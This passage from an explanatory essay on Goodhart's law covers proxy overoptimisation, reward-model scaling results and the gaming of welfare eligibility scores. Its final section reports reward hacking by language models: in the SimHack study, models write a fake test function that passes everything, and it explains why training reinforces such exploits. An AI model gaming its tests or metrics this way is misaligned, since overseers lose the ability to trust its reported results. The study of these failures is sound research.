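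| Extremal | The proxy reaches values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings stop tracking damage | Records of extreme cases, or an understanding of the mechanism |
| Causal | Someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal | A teacher changes pupils' marks, which teaches them nothing | Knowledge of what causes what |
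| Adversarial | Other people exploit the measure for their own ends | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones | A forecast of how people will behave |

The cobra story may be a legend, but the rat farms outside Hanoi were real. The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which treats regressional failure as the easiest to overcome. This failure happens with any inexact measure, but an analyst who knows the size of the error can adjust for it. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the relationship between proxy and goal changes sharply, often in a range nobody has examined. The calculations that follow assume that nobody is trying to game the score.

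### Selecting harder on a noisy score

Suppose a hospital offers extra care to the patients with the highest scores, and each score is the patient's true need plus a random error. Need and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between score and need is 0.71.

If the hospital could see need directly and took the neediest 1%, their average need would be 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. If it takes the top 1% by score, their average score is 3.77 but their average need is only 1.88. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for a proxy with this kind of error:

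expected goal = average goal + (proxy − average proxy) × Var(goal) ÷ [Var(goal) + Var(error)]

With equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy is error. If the hospital takes the scores at face value, it will overestimate need, but it can correct for this by halving the scores. Being more selective does no harm, because expected need always rises with the score.

An agency that calculates the correlation between score and need only among the patients it selected could abandon a useful score. Among the top 1%, the correlation is only 0.30, because these patients all have similar scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use "benign" for cases in which the correlation among those selected shrinks towards zero while the goal keeps improving.

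Now suppose that a keying error adds 20 to one score in a thousand, regardless of the patient's need. The correlation across all patients falls only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.65, so an ordinary check would probably not detect the error. The table shows the average need of the selected patients.

| Patients selected | By need itself | By score | By score, with keying errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
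| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.38 | 0 |

Patients with keying errors make up a hundredth of the top 10%, a tenth of the top 1% and all of the top 0.1%, so a hospital that selects only the top 0.1% does no better than if it chose patients at random.

The keying errors are a crude version of *heavy-tailed* error, in which the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one is extreme and the other is ordinary. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average goal value among the selected cases falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. They also proved that if the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and the goal has no upper limit,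 the average among the selected cases rises without limit.

The goal can have a heavy tail too. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which optimisation remains useful as long as the goal has a heavier tail than the error. This may help a tax office, since a few people hide enormous incomes and a very high estimate of unpaid tax may therefore reflect a large debt. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the tail of the error determines which form occurs.

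These results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is often untrue. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which only people with middling values of the goal are affected by error, though the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of the goal. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling people with large positive errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. As the threshold rises, the average value of the goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. A checker therefore needs to know who gets the large errors as well as how large they are.

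The most direct test is to examine the highest-scoring cases by hand. An agency with a good measure of the goal can calculate the average of that measure for the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% of scores, as in the table, and set its threshold below the point where the average starts to fall. A random sample will contain few of the very highest scores, so the agency should examine extra cases in that range. It can also cap the scores, so that no single error counts for too much. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can itself distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards may be penalised no more for a huge loss than for a moderately large one.

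### Over-optimisation curves

A proxy can also fail without any enormous errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A text generator produces three kinds of answer, and the proxy mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | How often it occurs | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
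| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between proxy and quality is 0.88, which most developers would welcome. Suppose the system generates several answers and shows the user the one with the highest proxy score. With one answer, average quality is 0.74. With four it rises to 0.84, because the system can usually replace a B with an A. After that, extra answers mostly increase the chance of finding a C. Average quality falls to 0.73 with 20 answers, slightly worse than with no selection, and to 0.47 with 100. A developer who tested 50 answers beforehand would have a 36% chance of seeing no C.

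The size of an error in the proxy is therefore a poor guide to the harm it can do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy is correct except that it rewards an intermediate step with a twentieth of the reward for reaching the final goal. After reaching the goal, the system must wait a long time before it can try again, so it scores highest by staying at the intermediate step forever.

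Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, measured curves of this kind in language models. Developers often train these models with a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers let a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. The large model's score was the goal and the smaller models' scores were the proxies. When the system picked the best of *n* answers, the goal followed this curve:

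gain in goal = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the system's output has moved from where it started, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. Performance on the intended goal peaks when *d* = *α* ÷ 2*β* and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

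This is good evidence that someone can forecast the effects of heavy optimisation from those of light optimisation, at least for one system and one method. The forecast doesn't apply to other methods. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the system itself instead of choosing among its answers, followed a different curve and moved much further from the starting point before performance on the intended goal peaked. An agency that measures a safe limit for one method would have to measure it again for another.

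Normally distributed error that is independent of the goal can't explain these curves, because optimising a proxy with that kind of error never makes performance on the goal fall. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed, so they suspect the errors depend on the goal. Answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes may also be ones people dislike.

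Gao and colleagues found that more training data raised the peak, but they had no clean formula for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since proposed that the best achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence the developers allow. *K* should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Ignoring constants, a developer who went from 1,000 comparisons to a million would double log *M* and, if *K* grew with it, raise the achievable gain by about 41%.

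The researchers tested the formula on proxies trained with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Both fit far better than a straight line, which explained only 57.1%, so more data clearly brings diminishing returns. Here too, a large model stood in for people. The researchers used its scores to find each peak, which a developer with no measure of the goal couldn't do.

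*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found four possible patterns in how results on the intended goal change as optimisation continues: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a recovery. An agency that stopped optimising at the first decline would be right in the second and third cases but would miss the recovery in the fourth. The paper also points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every option still ranks them perfectly, so optimising it does no harm.

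### When one feature uses up another

An agency can also raise a proxy by diverting resources from things the proxy leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features that people value. More of each is better, but resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible value. The proxy includes only some of these features. The paper proves that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits will be at its minimum.

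The proof is short. If an unmentioned feature were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in the proxy. The proxy would go up, so the optimiser could not have finished. The argument needs three assumptions:

- Every feature uses up some of the same limited resources, and the optimiser can exchange a little of one for a little of another.
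- More of any feature in the proxy always improves the proxy.
- The proxy stays the same, and the optimiser pushes it as far as it will go.

The first assumption is often only partly true. A benefits office that measures only speed gains nothing by dropping good manners if they take no time, but it has a reason to cut careful checking because checking does take time.

Driving some features to their minimum may do no net harm, since the gains elsewhere could outweigh the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called *compactness* in a second theorem, roughly that going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, maximising an incomplete proxy eventually makes the outcome arbitrarily bad, provided that some feature the proxy omits can fall low enough.

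Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because, if a feature's minimum isn't very low, the theorem doesn't show that anything gets worse. It is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

His example has two features, *x* and *y*, which could be speed and accuracy in a benefits office. The total value is *x* + *y*. Neither feature can fall below 0, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* to at most 20. If the office maximises speed alone, it ends with *y* at 0 and *x* at about 4.25, wherever it starts. The middle column of the table assumes that the office uses up its spare capacity before it sacrifices any accuracy.

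| Starting point | Value at the start | Value once spare capacity runs out | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58, at (3.58, 3) | 4.25, at (4.25, 0) |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6, at (4, 2) | 4.25, at (4.25, 0) |

With the same proxy and the same resources, the first office ends up much worse off and the second slightly better off. A well-run office has more to lose from optimising a single measure than a badly run one. Both would have done better to stop earlier. The last stretch does the most damage to the first office, where *y* falls from 2 to 0 as *x* rises from 4 to 4.25.

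Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. *Minimal Balance* holds if at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum in every best achievable state. When it holds, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. When it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are today. The office at (3, 3) meets both conditions, but the one at (2, 2) meets only Minimal Balance.

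Actual Balance is the more useful condition for a practitioner because it requires only a judgement about which states are better, not numbers. A manager can list what the proxy leaves out and ask experienced staff, for each item, whether things overall would be worse than now if that item fell as low as it could go, however good the measured figure looked. If the answer is yes for any item, the agency shouldn't maximise the proxy without protecting that item.

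One way to protect it is to raise its minimum. If the law required the office in the example to keep accuracy at 2 or above, maximising speed would end at (4, 2), with a value of 6. With a minimum of 3, the first office would end at its 6.58. The agency would still have to measure accuracy well enough to notice when it fell below the minimum.

These theorems describe where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there. Neth notes that forecasting the speed would need further assumptions about the path. An office may never reach the final state because its budget runs out or the government changes. The theorems also describe an agency that keeps changing the world to raise its proxy. To estimate the effect of choosing a smaller share of cases from a fixed list, an analyst needs the selection calculations instead.

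### What a correlation can guarantee

An agency may know little about its proxy except how well it correlates with the goal in current practice. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked out in *Correlated Proxies* how much reassurance that correlation provides. They start from a *base policy*, the existing way of doing things, and call a proxy correlated if it correlates positively with the goal in the situations that arise under that policy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that achieves the goal less well than the base policy does.

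Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives normally. In one traffic simulation, a system trained to maximise average speed used self-driving cars to block the on-ramps to a motorway. Traffic on the motorway moved freely, which raised the average, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so data on normal driving would not have shown the problem.

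If *r* is the correlation under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

gain in goal ≥ (1 ÷ *r*) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)]

with both gains in standard deviations. The quantity *χ*² measures how far the new policy departs from the old one. If an agency used to pick cases at random and now takes only the top one in *k*, *χ*² is *k* − 1. The table applies the formula to a proxy with a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed scores. The last column shows the gain if the goal and the proxy also follow a normal distribution jointly, so that their relationship is the same at the extremes as in the middle.

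| Cases selected | *χ*² | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed gain in goal | Gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Top tenth | 9 | 1.75 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| Top hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | −4.13 | 2.13 |

A correlation of 0.8 guarantees some benefit if the agency selects the top half, but selecting the top tenth could still cause a small loss, and selecting the top hundredth a very large one. These are worst cases, and most real proxies will do better. But an agency that expects the gains in the last column is assuming something about extreme cases that the correlation doesn't establish.

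The formula also suggests a remedy: penalising the system for departing from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in several simulations. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. In the diabetes simulation, it put saving money on insulin ahead of patients' health. The table shows the median score on the true goal over five runs, where numbers closer to zero are better.

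| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | Proxy with the best penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The results depended heavily on what the penalty applied to. In the diabetes simulation, penalising unusual insulin doses gave −73.4 at best, no better than the base policy. Slightly low doses, each close to normal, can together lead to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising unusual combinations of glucose level and dose gave −47.6. An agency should likewise check both whether each decision looks normal and where people end up. The table makes the remedy look easier than it is, though, because the researchers used the true goal to choose the best penalty strength.

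### Remedies and what they require

Every remedy requires the agency to measure something beyond the original proxy.

| Remedy | What the agency must be able to measure |
|---|---|
| Use several proxies at once | Each extra proxy, and whether their errors have a common cause |
| Change the proxy over time | Every feature that might matter, and how much value each adds for the resources it uses |
| Stop early | Whether the goal is getting better or worse, soon enough to act, and whether the proxy is responsible |

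Combining several proxies helps most when their errors are unrelated. If the hospital averages two scores with independent normal errors, the average need of its top 1% rises from 1.88 to 2.18. If both scores contain the same error, the second adds nothing. A keying error of 20 in one score still adds 10 to the average of the two, enough to put the patient at the top of the list. But if the hospital uses the lower of the two scores, a single keying error has almost no effect, because both scores would have to be wrong, which would happen to about one patient in a million.

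Extra proxies can also reveal a conflict that a single proxy hides. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to sort items into a hierarchy of groups. The agent found that it could improve the coherence measure by making ever smaller groups, until the deepest levels contained single items. The developers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. In more than 150 attempts across 15 runs, the agent never met all three usability criteria at once. The developers concluded that the criteria conflicted, so better tuning would not have helped and someone had to decide which criterion mattered most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem still applies to any feature that all the proxies leave out, however many an agency adds.

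Changing the proxy can in theory lead to the best possible outcome. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the agency repeatedly finds the features that add the most and the least value for the resources they use, and shifts resources between them while holding everything else constant. Neth objects that an agency able to measure all this would hardly need a proxy. Many agencies could realistically do something more modest instead. They can choose a proxy that covers what people currently care about most, and review it before conditions have changed much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this improves outcomes near the starting point if the optimiser wastes no resources. For example, a benefits office with a long backlog might measure speed this year and accuracy once the backlog has gone.

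Stopping early requires the least from an agency. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect on the goal as stopping training sooner. Neth's version requires only a sense of whether things are improving or getting worse. But even this can be hard to judge, because harm may appear late or have another cause. If claimants start to complain, the cause may be the new target or a change in the law that made claims more complicated. An agency can tell which by leaving some offices on the old system for comparison.

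The benefits office that started at (3, 3) shows how much delay matters. Suppose it has used up its spare capacity, so its value is at the peak of 6.58, and it now raises speed by 0.1 a month by sacrificing accuracy. After one month the value has slipped to 6.52. If figures take three months to arrive, managers learn of the drop in month four, when the value is 6.04 and almost all the gain has gone. If figures take six months, they learn of it in month seven, when accuracy has already reached zero and the value is 4.25.

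Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly conclude from their model that an optimiser should not change the world faster than people can react. If the office with the six-month delay raised speed by only 0.05 a month, managers would get the warning while the value was still 6.17, above where it started. Slower change is safer only if their figures are precise enough to show the first monthly fall, which would be less than 0.03.

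## Forecasting how people will respond to the measure

When an agency bases benefits or penalties on a score, people have a reason to change whatever the score depends on. Claimants may do this, as may the clerks who enter their answers and mayors who want more voters to qualify. Much of this behaviour is predictable, because people are more likely to change something when they can gain a lot by doing so with little money or effort.

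*Strategic classification* treats this problem as a game with two moves. The decision-maker chooses a rule, and then people who know the rule change their features (the facts about them that the rule uses) if the benefit outweighs the effort or expense. A designer who thinks ahead picks the rule that will be most accurate after people have responded, even if another rule fits the old records better. *Performative prediction* is broader, covering any prediction that changes what it predicts once people act on it. For example, the teenagers in West Dakota who took more risks after a model rated them safe made its predictions wrong without trying to game it.

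### A television that earns a benefit

Suppose a district has 50 poor households and 50 better-off ones, and the government can afford to help 50. Its records show that 40 of the poor households and 10 of the others have no television, so it decides to pay $100 to each household without one. Half of the television owners in each group then hide their sets, which costs them $20 because they have a relative nearby to look after it. Hiding a set would cost the other owners $200, so they don't.

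| Households that appear to have | Poor | Better off | Share who are poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No television, in the old records | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| No television, once this earns $100 | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| An earth floor, before or after | 35 | 15 | 70% |

If the government picks 50 of the 75 apparent non-owners at random, it will reach about 30 poor households. It would have reached 35 by asking about floors, which looked like the worse question in the old records. Nobody will tear up a concrete floor to get a $100 benefit. If the benefit were worth $300, every owner would hide their television and the answers would contain no information.

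Updating the rule may not help. A new survey would show that floors now predict poverty better than televisions, so the government would switch to floors. People would then stop hiding their televisions, the next survey would show televisions predicting poverty better again, and the government would switch back.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, produced the same cycle in a simulation designed to show how much damage manipulation can do. An ordinary statistical rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining made it alternate between two bad rules. A rule that accounted for manipulation had an error of 6.9 once people responded, but 7.3 on the original data, so anyone comparing the two rules on past records would have chosen the ordinary one.

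### Three questions for each input

A designer can make a rough forecast by asking, for each input, who can change it, what they would have to give up to do so, and whether the change would also serve the goal. The designer of a poverty score might answer these questions as follows.

| Input | Who can change it | Cost of the change | Does the change serve the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | The household | Low to hide it, higher to do without it | No |
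| Floor material | The household | High | No |
| Formal job | The worker | High, since avoiding one means giving up wages | No, it may keep the family poor |
| Children's school attendance | The household | Moderate | Yes, if the programme also aims to educate children |
| Any answer on the form | The interviewer or a local official | Low, unless somebody checks | No |

The designer then weighs how hard each input is to change against the value of the benefit, and considers how much people know about the rule. An input that is easy to change may be safe to use if the benefit is small or if nobody realises that the rule uses it.

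### Who changes the answers

The last row of the table is easy to forget, but it probably mattered most in Colombia. From 1994, Colombian municipalities interviewed households in poorer neighbourhoods, and a formula turned their answers into a score from 0 (the poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003.

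At first, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held more interviews around local elections. Municipal officials learned the formula some time after July 1997, and a sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores at exactly 47. Camacho and Conover also searched for municipalities where an unusual number of families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% scored below 47 and 91% were recorded after 1997. Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, which suggests that people had usually altered the answers rather than the scores. Recalculating the scores would therefore have revealed little of the manipulation.

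A change in the economy probably didn't cause the break, because household surveys that didn't affect benefits showed no such break. The break was larger where mayoral elections were closer. It seemed to be smaller where more people read newspapers and more community organisations monitored officials, though that evidence is weaker. Some households reportedly hid their belongings, or borrowed children to make their families look larger, but this wouldn't explain the link with elections. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate that the manipulation was equivalent to 7% of Colombia's health and social security budget. The designers could have foreseen the danger by asking who would gain from a low score, since mayors wanted votes and their municipalities processed the interviews.

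In the country of Georgia, households themselves gamed the score. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) studies a programme whose cash payments fall in steps as a household's score rises, with an especially large drop at 65,000. The distribution of first-round scores was smooth at that point. Households could ask for a new assessment a year later, and about 30% of those just above the line did so, compared with about 10% of those just below it. The rate of reassessments started by the agency showed no such jump.

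Households that asked for a second visit became less likely to report livestock, while their land and buildings stayed the same. A forecaster could have predicted this by asking how hard each asset is to change, because a family can sell or hide a cow before an inspector arrives but can't do the same with a house. McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that manipulation added at least 25% to what the government had originally spent on the households they studied.

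Some of the jump in appeals at 65,000 may have been honest, because a family whose first score was wrong has more reason to appeal if the mistake costs it money. The families who responded to the threshold were also somewhat poorer than others near it. But honest appeals alone wouldn't explain why the livestock disappeared. Requests didn't jump at any of the other thresholds, where less money was at stake, so a government could probably reduce gaming by replacing one large drop with several small ones.

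### What a change costs

Designers usually have to guess how hard an input is to change, but Björkegren and colleagues measured it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. Many Kenyan lenders use similar apps to decide who gets a small loan. In some weeks, everyone who uploaded their data received the same payment. In others, the app paid each person for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.

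The researchers assumed that each extra change is harder than the last. If changing a behaviour by *d* units costs ½*cd*², and each unit earns a reward *β*, a person will continue until the next unit costs as much as the reward, which happens at *d* = *β* ÷ *c*. From the experiment, the researchers estimated *c* at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, with money in cents. A reward of one cent each would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts but make about two more calls.

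Gaming does the most damage to a prediction when it is easier for some people than for others. If everyone made ten extra calls, they would all waste time but their ranking would stay the same. In Nairobi, people near the top of the range found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as people near the bottom. Gaming can improve a decision if it is easiest for the people the programme is meant to help. For example, a long queue for free food may put off richer people, whose time is worth more to them.

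In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that they had a high income, were intelligent or had some other characteristic. The researchers compared an ordinary rule with one that accounted for manipulation. The ordinary rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The other rule kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.11 cents, because people could easily change how many texts they sent. Some participants saw the exact formula and a calculator, while others learned only which characteristic the app was predicting. The table shows the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error) across all characteristics.

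| | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule that allows for manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the ordinary rule 23% less accurate. An agency that switched to the other rule when it disclosed its formula would lose only 9.3%.

This is good evidence that allowing for manipulation can work with real people and real money, but how much it helps is less certain. Phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income, so all the rules were weak. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily be due to chance. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say they preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed, so the ordinary rules may have been easier to game than most.

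Their model also overestimated the harm, predicting an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rules when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the other rules was close, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. A forecast like this may be more reliable for choosing between two rules than for estimating how badly a rule will fail.

Few agencies can run such an experiment, so the researchers also asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond. Their answers implied that calls were 1.4 times as hard to change as texts, when the true figure was about 14. But in a simulation, a rule based on these guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement for income, though none for intelligence. Rough estimates of how hard each input is to change can therefore be useful, at least when they rank the inputs correctly.

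Some inputs that people can easily change still contain useful information, and in the researchers' simulations it was better to give these inputs less weight than to drop them. Retraining also worked for a while. Its results came close to those of the rule that accounted for manipulation after about four rounds, then got worse.

### Televisions and jobs in Indonesia

Governments that use possessions to measure poverty worry that people will stop buying useful things in order to look poor. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, found little sign of this in Indonesia. In 2015 the government interviewed 25 million households to decide who should receive help. The researchers arranged for the questionnaire to ask about flat-screen televisions in some randomly chosen provinces and about the number of rooms in others. They also varied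 whether it asked about SIM cards or toilets.

Six months later, in a separate survey, households in the provinces with the television question were 15% less likely to report owning a flat-screen set. But shops there had sold just as many televisions as shops elsewhere, and the researchers attribute at least 96% of the fall to false answers. After another year, the difference in answers had disappeared. The other questions had no detectable effect on what people reported, and the number of active SIM cards didn't fall either.

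People hid televisions but didn't give them up, which fits the fact that hiding one is easier. They also didn't know the formula, which the government keeps secret, so the experiment can't show what they would have done if they had known how much a television counted. The question on one form led people to give false answers in a separate survey, which played no part in deciding who got help. This still did some harm, because officials use that survey to measure poverty and the false answers made it less accurate.

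Jobs may be more of a concern. Pritadrajati, in *Does Social Assistance Disincentivise Employment, Job Formality, and Mobility?*, compared people in households that received Indonesian cash transfers with similar people in households that didn't. The government judged poverty mainly from possessions and housing for the 2005 transfers, but also used information about people's work for those of 2008 and 2013. After the later transfers, employment among recipients fell by about 2% and formal employment by about 8%, whereas formal employment eventually rose after the 2005 transfers.

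Pritadrajati wrote on the Devpolicy blog that recipients had become less likely to move into formal jobs, but no more likely to leave them. This is probably because a formal job makes income visible to the government, so families near the line may have feared losing future help. The effects were small and didn't last. The government did not assign the transfers at random, and the rounds differed in other ways, including the state of the economy, so the use of job data may not fully explain the effects. But formal work fell similarly in Uruguay when the government tied benefits explicitly to registered earnings.

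Avoiding a formal job to keep benefits is a worse response than hiding a television, because it may keep the family poor for longer, whereas a false answer sends money to the wrong family. A designer should be especially careful with any input that people can improve only by doing something the programme is meant to discourage.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

Many agencies respond to the threat of gaming by keeping their formulas secret. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) describes how the IRS hides both its formula for scoring tax returns and the scores themselves, because taxpayers might use them to avoid an audit. Judges have accepted this argument. The US Freedom of Information Act also lets agencies withhold law-enforcement methods if disclosure could help people get around the law. One version of the argument is that if the IRS revealed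 which groups it audits most, everyone else could cheat with less fear of an audit.

Cofone and Strandburg reply that agencies overstate the risk. Disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if the proxy is loosely tied to what the agency cares about, people can change it in practice, and the change leads to a wrong decision. Most people can't alter the data an agency holds about them, so they would have to change their behaviour, and a complicated model makes it hard to know which behaviour to change. Some changes are welcome. A borrower who starts paying on time after learning that late payments count has become a better risk. Other people may use what they learn to correct a mistake in the agency's prediction.

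The Kenyan results give the agencies some support. When the formula was hidden, participants changed their behaviour in the wrong direction more often than the right one, and the predictions stayed about as accurate as before. Secrecy makes most sense when an input is easy to change, changing it does nothing for the goal, and the people with the most to gain don't already know the formula. It also suits a proxy that works only while the people it targets don't know about it. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a gang's meeting place, which helps the police identify drug dealers until the gang finds out and meets elsewhere.

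But a secret formula can leak, and determined people can work it out. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study how a phone-based lender approved loans, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Relying on secrecy may leave a lender with no warning before a loss like that. A lender that assumes from the start that people know its formula will choose inputs that are harder to fake.

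Cofone and Strandburg's argument is stronger when an input is hard to change, when someone with no stake in the decision records it, or when changing it serves the goal. They are also right if the likely cheats are insiders. The break in Colombia's scores appeared after officials learned the formula. To prevent the cheating through secrecy, the government would have had to keep the formula from the people who ran the system. Hiding it from the public would only have made it harder for newspapers and community groups to spot the cheating.

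### When the decision-maker benefits from a loose proxy

Cofone and Strandburg point out that agencies decide how easy their systems are to game as well as how much to disclose. An agency with a loose proxy can spend money and effort replacing it with a tighter one, or it can keep the loose one and hide it. Secrecy often takes less of both, but the people the agency misjudges bear the harm. An official who warns that disclosure would lead to gaming is also admitting that the system relies on things people can change without deserving a different decision.

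A loose proxy can also be useful to the people in charge. Colombian politicians could turn a poverty score into votes. An American state can lower its payment error rate by refusing food assistance to families with complicated incomes, and the IRS's no-change rate looks better when taxpayers don't reply to its letters. Nobody has shown that the states or the IRS do this on purpose, but when a measure is secret as well as loose, outsiders have little chance of finding out whether officials are exploiting it deliberately.

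The three questions are therefore as useful for testing a claim that something must stay secret as for designing a score. An agency that wants to withhold something should be able to name the input people would change, say who would change it and how difficult or expensive that would be, and explain why the decision would then be wrong. It can withhold that detail and publish the rest, which might include the target, the list of inputs and the error rates for different groups, but not the exact weights. Indonesia already does part of this by making its questions public and keeping only the formula secret.

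Partial secrecy may also lead people to turn down work that wouldn't have affected their benefits, because they know that their job counts but not how much. Pritadrajati points out that machine-learning models could reduce this problem, if people give up trying to influence a rule they can't understand, or worsen it, if people avoid anything that might count against them. Little is known about which is more likely. A government that doesn't want to disclose its formula could still promise that, for a fixed period, families won't lose their benefits for taking a formal job.

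## Forecasting how a learning system will exploit its objective

A system that learns by trial and error can exploit a score without knowing what the score is for, unlike a family that hides its television because it knows why the government is asking about it. This happens because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. *Specification gaming* means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. People often call it *reward hacking* when the objective is a reward. Developers now use trial and error to improve language models, and an agency that builds a decision system on such a model inherits the behaviour this training produces. Before building the system, the agency needs to know whether it will game its objective, when this is likely and what form it will take.

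### How trial and error finds a loophole

In each round of reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour behind above-average scores more likely. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained small language models on programming problems this way. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and code that passed the tests earned 3 more. But the instructions mentioned a test function without showing it, and if a model wrote its own, the checker would run it. A model that wrote a test function approving everything therefore got full marks.

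Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem. Fifteen compile but fail, earning 0.5 points each, and one contains a fake test and earns 3.5. The average score is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.73. The algorithm measures each score in standard deviations from the average, so the attempt with the fake test gets +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. On an easier problem, eight of the other fifteen attempts might succeed honestly and also earn 3.5. The fake test would then get only +0.88, the same as each correct answer. The algorithm therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems that the model can rarely solve honestly.

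The number of attempts also matters. If a model writes a fake test in 1% of attempts, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of including one, and 64 attempts have a 47% chance. Once one appears, the algorithm cannot distinguish it from a real solution by its score.

In the video game CoastRunners, the designers wanted a boat to finish a race quickly, but they rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The trained agent drove in circles and repeatedly hit the same targets instead of finishing. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind included this well-known example in a 2020 collection of such cases.

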